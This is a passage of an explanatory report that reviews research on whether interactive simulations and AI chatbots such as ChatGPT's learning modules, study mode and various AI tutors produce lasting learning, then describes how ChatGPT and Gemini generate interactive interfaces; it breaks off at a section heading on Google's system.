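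Two other reviews favor PhET. In 2021, Banda and Nzabahimana reviewed 31 studies from the previous decade and concluded that the simulations can significantly improve conceptual understanding in physics. *Meta-analysis of the integration of PhET simulations in teaching calculus-based physics* (Rafon-Paghubasan, Sales and Prudente, 2026) combined 27 studies and found a medium effect, with "limited and inconclusive" evidence of publication bias. Bias is unlikely to explain all of these results, but an effect of around 0.3 or 0.4 seems a safer expectation than 0.8.

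### Moving visuals compared with still ones

Most of these studies compared lessons with a digital tool to lessons without one, so they don't show how much movement adds to an explanation with a still picture.

*Gender imbalance in instructional dynamic versus static visualizations* comes closest to answering this. It combined 46 studies with 5,474 participants, who learned either science and math topics or manual tasks. Moving visuals had an advantage of 0.23 standard deviations, which would put the average person who learned from a moving visual ahead of about 59% of those who learned from a still one. The advantage was larger, at 0.36, in samples with a higher proportion of men. The researchers concluded that the mix of men and women may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about which kind of visual is better.

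Even this doesn't isolate the effect of the sliders, because a moving visual can be an animation that people only watch. Controlling the visual might help them learn or distract them. To find out, researchers would have to compare students who move the sliders with students who watch a recording of the same changes.

### An experiment with simulations and real equipment

In *Leveraging generative artificial intelligence for simulation-based physics experiments*, Ben-Zion, Carroll and colleagues (2025) give an example of how a simulation can help and how the advantage can disappear. They studied an introductory physics course for life science students at a large American university in spring 2025. The course began with 187 students, most in their third year or beyond.

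The lab was about electric potential, which is measured in volts and changes with distance from an electric charge. Equipotential lines connect points with the same potential, much as contour lines on a map connect places at the same height. They are invisible, so the topic is a good candidate for a simulation.

Some students put metal objects into a tub of conductive liquid, connected them to a battery, measured the voltage at various points and drew the lines on graph paper. Others used a ready-made simulation in which they could place charges, drag them around, change their size with a slider and click to draw a line. A third group used a detailed prompt from the researchers to have the AI model Claude write a similar simulation, then tested it and asked for corrections.

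Students answered five multiple-choice questions at the end of the lab. Both simulation groups scored significantly higher than the equipment group, but did not differ significantly from each other. The type of lab accounted for about 36% of the variation in scores. Students also liked the simulations more. When the researchers asked them to compare the lab with the previous week's, 45 of the 68 who used the ready-made simulation preferred the new lab, as did 48 of the 66 who made their own simulation, but only 5 of the 27 who used the equipment.

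The advantage did not show up again on the midterm, at most a few weeks after the lab, or on the final exam more than two months later. The three groups did about equally well on both, even on the questions about electric potential. Ben-Zion and colleagues had expected this, because all the students had the same lectures, homework and review sessions in between. The equipment group could have caught up. If so, the simulation helped students understand the topic sooner, but the rest of the course would have taught it to them anyway. A student who relies on ChatGPT instead of a course would not have those other lessons, so they might gain more from a good simulation or be hurt more by a poor one.

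The immediate result also has weaknesses. The researchers assigned whole lab sections, not individual students. Three teaching assistants each taught one section with the ready-made simulation and one in which students made their own, with the method for each section chosen at random. A fourth assistant taught the only section with real equipment, so that group may have done worse partly because of its assistant. The questions may also have favored the simulations. A simulation draws an equipotential line at a click, while students with the tub have to work out its shape from their measurements. Those students may learn things about measurement that five conceptual questions don't cover.

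The paper's account of an earlier PhET study, from 2005, is more favorable. Students who worked with simulated circuits before handling real ones understood circuits better than students who used only real equipment, and they were also better at working with the real components and describing what happened. The difference lasted until the end of the term. Ben-Zion and colleagues point out that the students in 2005 had covered the topic in lectures before the lab, in a course without modern interactive teaching, so the equipment group had less opportunity to catch up. The University of Colorado, the home of PhET, was involved in both studies, so similar experiments by researchers with no connection to the university would be useful.

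### How much guidance do students need?

Education researchers have debated for decades whether students should discover ideas for themselves. In 2006, Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued that teaching with minimal guidance does not work for beginners. Their argument draws on cognitive load theory, which Sweller developed. Experts remember how to solve familiar types of problems, but beginners have to try one thing after another, which takes up the working memory they need to learn from the attempts. The three researchers therefore recommended explicit instruction and worked examples, which show every step of a solution. For Ohm's law, a teacher would work out the current for two different resistances and explain why it changed, before students tried their own values.

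Cindy Hmelo-Silver, Ravit Golan Duncan and Clark Chinn replied in 2007 that good inquiry lessons guide students. The teacher chooses the question, divides the investigation into manageable steps, gives hints and explains things when needed, so students can still explore with much less risk of getting lost.

Louis Alfieri and colleagues examined unguided and guided discovery separately in a 2011 meta-analysis of 164 studies. Students who had to discover things without help did worse than students who received explicit instruction (an effect size of 0.38). This supports the critics, although the people who replied to them had not been defending unguided discovery. Students who got support, such as feedback, worked examples or requests to explain their reasoning, did better than students with other kinds of instruction (an effect size of 0.30).

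The research on digital tools supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. In Hillmayr and colleagues' meta-analysis, the average effect was 0.61 when a teacher supported the students and 0.37 when nobody did. Only five studies had no support, so the difference could easily be due to chance. When teachers had received training in the tool, the average effect was 0.84, compared with 0.56 in the other studies. Teacher training was the only characteristic Hillmayr and colleagues examined that made a statistically significant difference overall. Trained teachers presumably know which settings are worth trying and what students tend to misread, but researchers who organized training may also have run better lessons in general.

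The type of feedback also matters. Hillmayr and colleagues cite earlier research in which feedback that explained an answer had the largest effect, followed by feedback that gave the correct answer, and then feedback that showed only whether the student was right. A slider shows a result without explaining it. A student who expected the hypotenuse to double sees that it grew from 5 to about 7.21, but still has to work out why. ChatGPT's written explanation could help if it addressed the student's mistake, but the student would have to mention the mistake first.

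Rafon-Paghubasan and colleagues found that PhET improved learning in guided inquiry, where students investigate a question with a teacher's help. They also found a large effect among high school students, particularly with exploratory approaches. This doesn't necessarily contradict the case for guidance, since exploring in a classroom is rarely the same as exploring alone. How much help is best probably depends on what a student already knows. A student new to the lens equation may need an example first, but once they can use it, they may learn more from looking for the point where the image disappears.

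### What a module in a chat can supply

In Ben-Zion and colleagues' study, the students who used the ready-made simulation had specific tasks. They placed one charge, measured the potential at several distances and compared the results with a formula. Then they added more charges, looked for places where the potential was zero and discovered that these exist only when the charges have opposite signs. Few students would probably have thought to look for this on their own. OpenAI's announcement does not mention such tasks. A teacher quoted in it said the feature prompts students to think further, and a prompt could serve as a task if it is specific enough. "Find two resistances that give the same change in current" would be more useful than "Try moving the slider."

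OpenAI also did not mention asking students for a prediction. Developers can build this in, as *CircuTutor* (2026) does for problems about electric circuits. Students explore a circuit and commit to an answer before the software shows them the simulated result. It then explains the cause, tries to identify any misconception and sets a further exercise. Committing to an answer makes it harder for students to decide afterwards that they already knew the result. Nothing described so far stops a student using a ChatGPT module from moving the slider before making a prediction.

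ChatGPT could take over some of a teacher's work, since it can answer questions and suggest what to try next. Researchers have started to examine, in trials of AI tutors, whether it does this well enough to produce lasting learning. A classroom teacher also has the advantage of being able to see that a student is stuck or has stopped paying attention, even if the student doesn't ask for help.

It is less clear how much time students need. In most of the studies Hillmayr and colleagues reviewed, students used the tool over at least a week, and often for more than a month. Someone who asks ChatGPT about the lens equation may spend two minutes with the module. The high average for one-day studies suggests that even brief use can raise scores, at least soon afterward. But a day's lesson is much longer than two minutes and usually includes practice.

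Students can add some of what is missing themselves. With the lens module, for example, a student could set the focal length to 10 centimeters, write down where the image should be when the object is 15 centimeters away, and then move the slider to check the prediction against the correct answer of 30 centimeters. If the prediction was wrong, the student could ask ChatGPT to explain the mistake, then close the module and work out on paper where the image would be for an object 12 centimeters away.

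## Does learning with ChatGPT last?

Only a delayed test could show whether that student would still get a lens problem right a week later. OpenAI reported no such test when it launched the modules, and nobody appears to have published a trial of them since. Researchers have tested many other AI tools for learning, mostly chatbots. Students usually produce better work while they have the AI. When they later work without it, some do better than students who never had it, some do about the same and some do worse. How they do seems to depend a good deal on whether they asked the AI for explanations or for answers.

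The only evidence on the modules themselves is comments from early testing. Students said they understood better how variables relate, and parents said the modules gave them a more dynamic way to go through problems with their children. Educators said that tools like this could help students understand how concepts work instead of memorizing formulas, but this was a prediction. Grover, the math teacher quoted in the announcement, wrote that understanding why something works "helps concepts stick long term," which is a plausible point about teaching in general. OpenAI did not say how many people tested the modules, how it chose them or whether anyone disliked the modules.

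Comments like these can show that people find a tool usable and pleasant, but they are a poor guide to how much people learned. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues for Stanford's AI Hub for Education, gives good examples. In one trial, Kreijkes and colleagues had 344 students in England, aged 14 and 15, study two passages by using a GPT-3.5 chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. The students preferred the chatbot and thought it helped them more, but those who used it without taking notes understood and remembered the least.

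In another trial, Taneja and colleagues had 124 people with a biology major study meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, using a text-only chatbot, a chatbot that also showed images, or a searchable textbook. Participants found the chatbots easier and more engaging than the textbook, but the text-only chatbot group scored lowest. The group whose chatbot showed images scored higher than the text-only group, which is mildly encouraging for visuals in a chat, but not higher than the textbook group.

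OpenAI could easily run a trial comparing the modules with still pictures. It would need about 400 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

### OpenAI's trial of study mode

OpenAI tested study mode, the setting in which ChatGPT guides students with questions and hints, and described the results in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026). More than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. A control group studied with Google Search, YouTube and similar resources, without Google's AI summaries. Two other groups used slightly different versions of study mode, in sessions of nominally 40 minutes.

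Students who had access to study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than the control group. This is a relative difference, so if the control group had averaged 60 points, the study mode groups would have averaged about 69. OpenAI did not report the spread of the scores, so we can't calculate an effect size. In neuroscience, the study mode groups did slightly better, but not by enough to rule out chance. OpenAI noted that technical problems had reduced some students' study time.

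The analysis counted everyone who was offered study mode, including students who hardly used it. This was sensible, because comparing only the keen users with the control group would have made study mode look better than it was. However, the control group had no AI. Students might have done just as well with ordinary ChatGPT, in which case the hints and questions were not what helped. OpenAI also described the results as early and reported no follow-up test.

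Walker and colleagues' review includes one independent trial that used study mode. In 2025, Kao and colleagues assigned 90 tenth-graders in Taiwan to one of three groups: inquiry activities with questions and feedback from study mode, feedback from classmates, or neither. The study mode group scored highest on argumentation and critical thinking. The result favors study mode, but it comes from one school and concerns skills quite different from using a formula.

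OpenAI took its own mixed results as a reason to develop new measures. Its Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite uses AI to find and grade moments of learning in students' conversations and to follow the same students over time. *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, a skeptical piece by a writer at Durham University, objected to a company inventing a new measure to show that its product works. The objection is fair for the AI-graded conversations, since a conversation can look like good teaching even when the student learns little. It is less fair for the rest of the suite, which includes established third-party tests and, where schools supply them, exam scores.

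### What OpenAI's partners have published

The largest test of the suite is in Estonia, where the University of Tartu and Stanford are working with OpenAI on a randomized trial of nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18. According to Apolitical, the researchers are combining chat logs with standardized tests and measures of motivation and persistence. ARY News' *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* reported that the first findings were expected later in 2026, but none seem to be out yet. This trial could be far more informative than the one on study mode because it lasts several months.

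OpenAI's other recent contribution is a trial at Bocconi University in Italy, which it summarized in *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026). Mariani, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked 1,053 first-year students for marketing recommendations for the university's store. They randomly gave students access to GPT-4o, training in causal reasoning, both or neither. Students with GPT-4o scored almost a full point higher on a five-point scale, and the training led to a wider range of ideas. One author was a paid contractor for OpenAI.

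The students had ChatGPT while they wrote, so the extra point shows how good their assisted work was, not whether they had become better at marketing. OpenAI seems aware of the difference. In its education newsletter, *A consequential moment for AI and education*, it called research on AI and learning "early and mixed" and acknowledged that AI could shortcut learning. The newsletter also describes the first meeting of OpenAI's Learning Lab, a network of outside researchers, educators and builders, but announces no new results on study mode or the modules.

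### Better practice, worse exams

The best-known evidence for that risk is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), in which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues describe a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The trial ran in fall 2023 in about fifty math classes in grades 9 to 11, according to PsyPost, and consisted of four 90-minute sessions.

One group practiced with only the textbook and their notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The students then took an exam without AI.

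An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the full results. During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group. If the textbook group had averaged 40 points both times, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 59 during practice and 33 on the exam.

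Most of the harm disappeared with GPT Tutor. Students who used it more than doubled their practice scores, but the researchers reported no matching gain on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots worked very well.

GPT-4 made more math mistakes than current models, so some students may have done worse because they learned from wrong answers. Newer models make fewer mistakes but also give students more complete solutions to copy, so it isn't clear whether students would do better or worse with them. A meta-analysis of studies in higher education, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference between model versions. However, its main example is GPT-3.5 against GPT-4, which is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

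### Why the scores can move in opposite directions

A practice score earned with AI measures what the student and the AI can do together. A student who pastes ten Ohm's law problems into ChatGPT may hand in ten correct answers without ever deciding whether to multiply or divide, a decision the student has to make alone on the exam.

Contractor and Reyes set out a simple economic model of this in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). A student who has to learn about a topic and write an essay on it chooses how much effort to put into research and how much into writing. The student tries to get the highest value of

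a × knowledge + b × essay quality − cost of effort,

where a and b represent how much the student cares about each. Both kinds of effort produce knowledge. Without AI, both also improve the essay.

AI can change this in two ways. It can act as a tutor, explaining what the student asks about, so the student learns more from the same research effort and has a reason to do more research. It can also write an essay of a certain quality however little the student does. The student's effort then no longer improves the essay, so the student does less of everything, including the research. The overall effect on knowledge depends on which change is larger.

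The same reasoning applies to a worksheet. Once ChatGPT can complete it, a student who only wants to hand it in has little reason to work on it, but a student who wants to understand the material still does. In the model, students delegate when the AI's essay is good enough compared with their own. Better AI should therefore lead more students to delegate, unless something makes them care more about the knowledge.

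Contractor and Reyes tested these ideas with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in spring 2025. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay. Some could use AI, including ChatGPT with GPT-4o, while the rest had ordinary search and reference sites. Everyone then took a test without AI, and nearly all returned about a week later for another test and a second essay, also without AI.

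Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, an effect size of 0.28. Perhaps a fifth of this gain came from students breaking the rules during the test, which was more common in the AI group. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the lead was 3.9 points, an effect size of 0.21. The 95% confidence interval for this later lead runs from about 0 to 8 points, so AI probably helped a little but may not have helped at all.

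How students used the AI seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. The 61% of users who only worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, had test scores 0.34 standard deviations above the control group's on the first day and 0.24 above a week later. The 9% who only had it do the work for them wrote first essays that were 1.50 standard deviations better than the control group's, but their second essays, written alone, were slightly worse.

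That 9% was probably only six or seven people, and students chose how to use the AI. The ones who delegated may have been less interested in the topic from the start. Contractor and Reyes therefore looked at six other experiments in which researchers steered randomly chosen students toward a particular way of using the same tool. In four of them, steering students toward doing more of the thinking themselves raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of those four, by Gallegos, written guidance on using AI raised later test scores in a Chilean econometrics course by 0.22 standard deviations. Steering made no clear difference in the other two experiments.

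Students may also give up sooner after getting used to help. In experiments with a total of 1,222 participants, Liu and colleagues found that AI assistance improved immediate performance but reduced persistence and performance afterward. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) puts the later loss at about 0.42 standard deviations and reports that it was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

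The pattern also appears outside experiments, in records from ALEKS, a math platform used in American schools and colleges. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares text problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems based on graphs, which are harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. According to Walker and colleagues, the odds of a correct answer on later supervised questions then fell by about 25% for text problems relative to graph problems. For students who had been getting 75% of such questions right, that would mean a drop to about 69%. This wasn't a randomized trial, but the comparison helps rule out other explanations, because most other changes in those years should have affected both kinds of problem.

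Grades can hide a loss of learning, so a school that judged AI by its students' grades might conclude that it had helped. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 grades at a large research university and found that they rose substantially in courses with more writing and coding, the tasks AI can most easily do.

### What newer trials found

The largest recent test of tutoring by current models had more favorable results. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 23, took a practice section of the GRE, the American exam for graduate school admission. They then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. Afterward they took a second test with new questions and no help. The AI tutors included 2026 models such as Gemini 3.5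 Flash and GPT-5.5 Pro.

People with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than people who watched videos, or between one and two extra correct answers out of 27. People with human tutors improved by 0.6 points more than those with AI tutors, a difference small enough for the researchers to call the two equivalent. They could establish equivalence for the math questions but not for the verbal ones. The cheapest tutor cost less than seven cents a session and the most expensive over $21. Since the cheapest did about as well as the human tutors, a school may not need the most powerful model.

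StudentBench shows that people can learn from a current chatbot and use what they learned without it, at least for the next hour. But watching unrelated videos is a weak comparison, and Northcutt and colleagues, who worked for the company Handshake AI, didn't compare the AI tutors with an hour of practice from a good textbook. They also didn't retest anyone later. People who volunteer for an hour of GRE tutoring probably want to learn, which makes them less likely to ask only for answers.

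Other trials used stronger comparisons. In an undergraduate physics course at Harvard, Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with an active learning class, in which students work on problems together. A later paper by other researchers, *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, reports that students in this trial learned more in less time with the AI tutor, and were more engaged and motivated. In a trial by researchers from Google and the math platform Eedi, 165 students in British schools chatted with either human tutors or LearnLM, Google's AI model for teaching, with human tutors checking its messages. Their paper, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), reports that students solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics after help from LearnLM, and 60.7% after help from the human tutors alone.

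Google also took part in a trial in Sierra Leone, which Walker and colleagues include in their review. For eight weeks, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning in half of their math lessons, with 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8. The students worked in pairs toward goals their teachers had set, and discussed the work as a class. They scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than students with standard lessons, and students already good at math gained more. This is one of the best results for AI in ordinary classrooms, but teachers were involved throughout, so it provides little evidence about how well a student learns alone with ChatGPT.

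When students used AI with less of this structure, the results were worse. Oreopoulos and colleagues studied 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 at 20 American schools, all of whom practiced on the same math platform. Some also had an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations. These students worked more slowly, answered fewer questions, and did no better overall on a delayed test. The tutor helped with only one practiced question, and only when students had to answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on.

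A trial in a university course on mathematical proofs had a similar result. One group of students got access to an AI system two homework assignments before the rest. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) reports that they scored about 2.7 points higher on homework during that period, after adjustment for earlier scores. Their advantage was gone by the second midterm, which students took without AI. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a later analysis of what appears to be the same trial, gives midterm averages of 69.95 for the early group and 71.52 for the others, a difference chance could easily produce.

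Two studies by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland, both released in October 2026, had opposite results. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses in fall 2025, and that the assistant reduced students' engagement and grades. The other study followed 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona with access to Goblins, an AI math tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. But Liu did not randomly assign students to use Goblins, and those who used it more may have been more motivated. The randomized trial is therefore better evidence, although 30 professors is a small number for a trial.

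### What is left after days or weeks

Few of these trials tested students more than a day later. The table shows five that did, as Walker and colleagues summarize them.

| Trial | Students | AI group and comparison | Delay | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heldreth and colleagues | 58 U.S. high school students | An interactive AI platform or a digital textbook | 3 to 7 days | AI group scored higher |
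| Contractor and Reyes | 211 U.S. undergraduates | AI allowed or forbidden | About 1 week | AI group scored slightly higher |
| Gardella and colleagues | 22 U.S. programming students | GitHub Copilot or a human partner | About 1 week | No improvement from AI |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | 6,997 U.S. middle schoolers | Math practice with or without an AI tutor | Delayed test | No overall difference |
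| Barcaui | 85 Brazilian undergraduates | ChatGPT or traditional study resources | 45 days | AI group scored lower |

The trial by Heldreth and colleagues is the closest to ChatGPT's modules. It tested Learn Your Way, a platform that adapted a neuroscience text to the student and added interactive content, quizzes and feedback. The trial had only 58 students and tested all these features together, so it can't show whether the interactive parts helped. The quizzes alone might explain the result, because recalling something is one of the better ways to remember it.

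Barcaui's trial had the longest delay before testing and the worst result for AI. Students prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT, then took a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group scored about 11 percentage points lower, but they had also spent an average of 3.2 hours on the presentation, compared with 5.8 for the other group. They may have learned just as much per hour and stopped when the presentation was done, which would still leave them less prepared for an exam.

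### How strong is the evidence overall?

In a collection of 1,686 papers, Walker and colleagues found only 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Some of the others had also tried to test cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 reported randomized trials or similar studies, but only 32 of those met the reviewers' standard. An AI model did the first round of screening and may have missed some good studies. Most of the papers in the collection are preprints, which other researchers have not formally reviewed.

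The reviewers concluded that students are more likely to learn from AI if it helps them make sense of unfamiliar material than if it does their assignments, but that neither use helps consistently. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, Education Week's article about the review, Schwartz (2026) also stressed that some uses look more promising than others and that nearly all come with caveats. Of the 52 papers, 42 were about tools for students, and most of the new ones were set in colleges. Only five of the new papers on student tools came from American schools. Walker and colleagues wrote that the evidence does not yet show that AI tools can produce long-term learning gains. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reached much the same conclusion about AI tutors in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* Researchers often evaluate how well these tutors teach, but rarely whether students remember the material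 later or can apply it to something new.

The economist David Deming is more optimistic. For *The education of an AI skeptic*, Deming (2026) read 75 studies and counted 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. Ten months earlier, he had argued that AI without guidelines was clearly harmful for learning, but newer trials changed his mind. Those trials deserve some weight, but the 75 studies include research on feedback and writing as well as learning, and counting them gives a trial with 20 students the same weight as one with 7,000.

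Deming also checked whether researchers were hiding bad results. Of the 14 studies with a public plan written before the data came in, 9 were positive, almost the same share as in the whole set. This is reassuring, but with only 14 studies, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to nearly nine in ten.

Averages also call for caution. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average effect of 0.19 (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29), which is plausible and similar to their own result after a week. But a meta-analysis that reported a larger benefit from ChatGPT for students was retracted after hundreds of other papers had cited it, according to the National Education Policy Center.

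### Does a module avoid the problem?

The modules may be safer than an ordinary chat because a student has to explore them. A student who asks how Ohm's law works and then tries different resistances is using ChatGPT to understand, which is the kind of use that had better results. The ALEKS data also fit this idea, since students were less likely to skip the work on graph problems.

But they probably did that work because the problems were hard to paste into a chatbot, and the modules don't have that obstacle. A student can even use a module just to get answers. If the homework asks for the hypotenuse of a triangle with legs of 5 and 12, the student can set the two sliders and copy down 13. The student has seen the triangle change, but has done no more thinking than someone with a calculator.

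The chat around the module is a bigger problem. ChatGPT gives a written explanation with the visual, and the student can paste the next homework problem directly below it. Study mode has instructions to guide students before giving them a solution, but the modules also appear in ordinary chats, and OpenAI did not mention anything that would make ChatGPT hold back solutions there. Even restrictions may not stop a student who wants to finish. ARY News reported that some students in Estonia have tried to get around them to find direct answers.

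Giving the answer isn't always harmful, though. In another trial in Walker and colleagues' review, Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5 on their work. Some immediately got the correct answer with an explanation, while others got encouragement and hints first. The students who got the answer immediately did better on the later test. This result may differ from the Turkish trial's because the American students had already done the work when they saw the answer, while students in Turkey could ask GPT Base for the solution before trying anything.

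If so, making students try first should help, but the evidence for that is also unclear. Singh and colleagues had 97 graduate students write hints for fixing faulty code, and let some of them see the AI's hints only after they had submitted their own. Those students wrote better hints, but did not do significantly better on the later test.

A module may give a curious student something better to do than read, but it does little to stop a student in a hurry from skipping to the answer. One possible improvement, based on the rule in Oreopoulos and colleagues' trial, is to hide the module's result until the student makes three correct predictions in a row. ChatGPT already offers quizzes, so it could add this check. A student could still open a new chat and ask for the answer.

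## How do fixed modules differ from interfaces the model composes?

OpenAI could add a prediction check to its March modules one topic at a time, because it has a list of topics. It would be harder to add one to a visual that doesn't exist until a student asks a question. ChatGPT has been able to compose such visuals since October 2026, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude have similar features.

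A team with about 70 topics can test every one before release. They can drag each slider to both ends, compare the results with a textbook and fix any errors, and each fix reaches every student. However, most questions get no visual, so a student who asks how a vaccine works or what a derivative is may get only text.

With a generated interface, the model composes a chart, calculator or diagram for a particular question, even one that nobody at the company anticipated. The company can test the model on sample questions and improve its instructions, but it can't check each visual before a student uses it.

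### Ready-made parts and free code

A model can generate an interface in two main ways. It can write a complete program, usually in HTML and JavaScript, the languages that web browsers run. Or it can choose parts from a library that people built beforehand and fill in the details.

Lynx's *OpenUI* documents one framework of this kind. The model writes short expressions such as Card(...) and Button(...), and the app replaces each one with a ready-made part from its library. The app's developers control what is in the library. For Ohm's law, a model might write the equivalent of "slider, resistance, 1 to 20 ohms" and "line graph, current against resistance," and the app would draw both.

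Developers can test each part in a library in advance, such as by checking that a slider works on a phone or that a graph labels its axes, but they can't test what the model will put into the parts. If the model supplies V = I/R instead of V = IR, the slider will move smoothly but give wrong answers. A model that writes its own code can make the same mistake, and it can also write a slider that doesn't work. However, it can draw things that the library has no part for.

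### How ChatGPT moved toward generated interfaces

On June 8, 2026, three months after the modules, OpenAI added interactive bar, line, pie and scatter charts to ChatGPT's answers. Users could ask for a chart, or ChatGPT could include one when it would make a trend or comparison clearer. The charts fell between fixed modules and interfaces the model composes, because they came in four set types but could show any numerical data. A student could get a line chart of how the boiling point of water falls with altitude, whether or not that was one of the modules' 70 topics. A chart isn't necessarily a simulation, though, and may be interactive only in that it shows an exact value when the user points at a line.

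In July, OpenAI opened a public beta of ChatGPT Sites, which lets users on some paid plans describe a website or small app and have ChatGPT build it. A teacher could make a lasting simulation with it, but would have to ask for it as a separate project rather than have it appear in an answer.

Starting August 21, interactive content on the web could appear piece by piece as ChatGPT created it, instead of only once all of it was finished. This would make little difference to a ready-made module, which is complete as soon as ChatGPT selects it, but it matters for content that takes a while to write.

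### Intelligent UI

On October 7, OpenAI released GPT-6 in ChatGPT with generated interfaces, which it calls Intelligent UI. OpenAI said this provides faster answers with visual content and interactive features that people can use directly. The examples in the release notes are side-by-side comparisons, diagrams, calculators, bill splitters and games. ChatGPT can choose the format automatically, including plain text when that works best.

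*With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive* (Wheatley, 2026), an article on the technology site SiliconANGLE, describes demonstrations from OpenAI's press briefing. In one, a user asked how to assemble a seven-speed bicycle, and ChatGPT showed the main parts, which the user could click to learn more about. In another, it planned a lamb roast with a recipe that recalculated the ingredients when the user changed the number of guests. The recipe is closer to a math module, since it has a variable and a result that depends on it. Users can also ask ChatGPT to make a text answer more interactive.

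OpenAI product manager Aarush Selvan said at the briefing that the goal was to make "learning complex topics easier." Selvan also mentioned recipes and trips, so Intelligent UI is a general feature, unlike the March modules.

According to Wheatley, ChatGPT makes these visuals from a library of components that the GPT-6 models were "pretrained on." If that is right, the model learned during training which parts exist and how to combine them. This would fit an earlier remark by OpenAI's Fidji Simo about an interface that "brings in the right components." But the sentence is a reporter's paraphrase and may use "pretrained" loosely. The word usually refers to the first stage of training, when a model learns from general text, and companies normally teach product-specific skills later. It is also unclear whether the model can add its own code. A bill splitter needs only a few number boxes and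 a formula, but a game has rules, and it is hard to see how a library could contain parts for every game users might request.

Users on Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans have GPT-6 Sol, while those on Free and Go have GPT-6 Luna. The rollout began on October 7 for paid plans and a day later for free users. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can now give you interactive answers* confirmed this at the time. OpenAI did not mention Edu plans in this entry.

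Intelligent UI works at every reasoning level from Instant to Extra High. It doesn't work with the Pro reasoning option, which uses a third model, GPT-6 Astra. A physics student who pays for Pro and selects that option for a difficult question will therefore get an answer without a generated interface, although someone on the free plan could get one for the same question.

### Do the March modules still exist?

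The fixed modules probably still exist, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. The October 7 entry in the release notes doesn't mention them, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced their retirement. It used the notes to announce the end of other features in 2026, including the Atlas browser and Pulse, which sent users daily updates. This is only weak evidence, because OpenAI could have let Intelligent UI take over the topics without announcing it. A model that can compose a recipe calculator can probably also compose a right triangle with two sliders, and a student couldn't easily tell which system had produced it.

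A Pro subscriber could investigate by selecting the Pro reasoning option and asking about the Pythagorean theorem. If a triangle with sliders appeared, the March module would be the most likely source, because the triangle couldn't come from Intelligent UI and isn't one of the four kinds of chart. If no triangle appeared, the test would be inconclusive, since the Pro option might not support the modules.

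### Google's generated interfaces

Google released generated interfaces almost a year before OpenAI did. On November 18, 2025, the day it launched Gemini 3, it began testing two in the Gemini app. One, visual layout, arranges an answer like a magazine page, with photos and interactive modules. With the other, dynamic view, Gemini designs and codes a custom interface in real time, according to Google's *Gemini 3 brings upgraded smarts and new capabilities to the Gemini app*. Google's *Use visual layout or dynamic view in Gemini Apps* says dynamic view is not available in the mobile app.

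In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2025) announced that the same approach was coming to AI Mode in Google Search, at first for paying subscribers in the United States. Their example for AI Mode was a biology question about how the enzyme RNA polymerase copies DNA into RNA and how the process differs between bacteria and more complex cells.

In April 2026, Google added simulations inside ordinary Gemini chats. *The Gemini app can now generate interactive simulations and models* (2026) gives the example of the moon orbiting the Earth, with sliders for the moon's initial velocity and the strength of gravity. This simulation is more complicated than most of ChatGPT's listed topics because the program has to calculate the moon's path moment by moment instead of putting numbers into one formula. In a correct simulation, the moon escapes if its starting speed is more than the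 square root of 2 (about 1.41) times the speed needed for a circular orbit. A student could find that limit by trial and error without knowing it beforehand.

Android Authority showed another example, a simulation of the double-slit experiment, in which light passes through two narrow openings and forms a striped pattern. At launch, users had to select Gemini's Pro model and ask it to "show me" or help them visualize something. In August, Android Authority's *Google expands Gemini's interactive models to even more users* (2026) reported that the feature was rolling out to all customers of Workspace, Google's tools for organizations.

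### How Google's system writes a page

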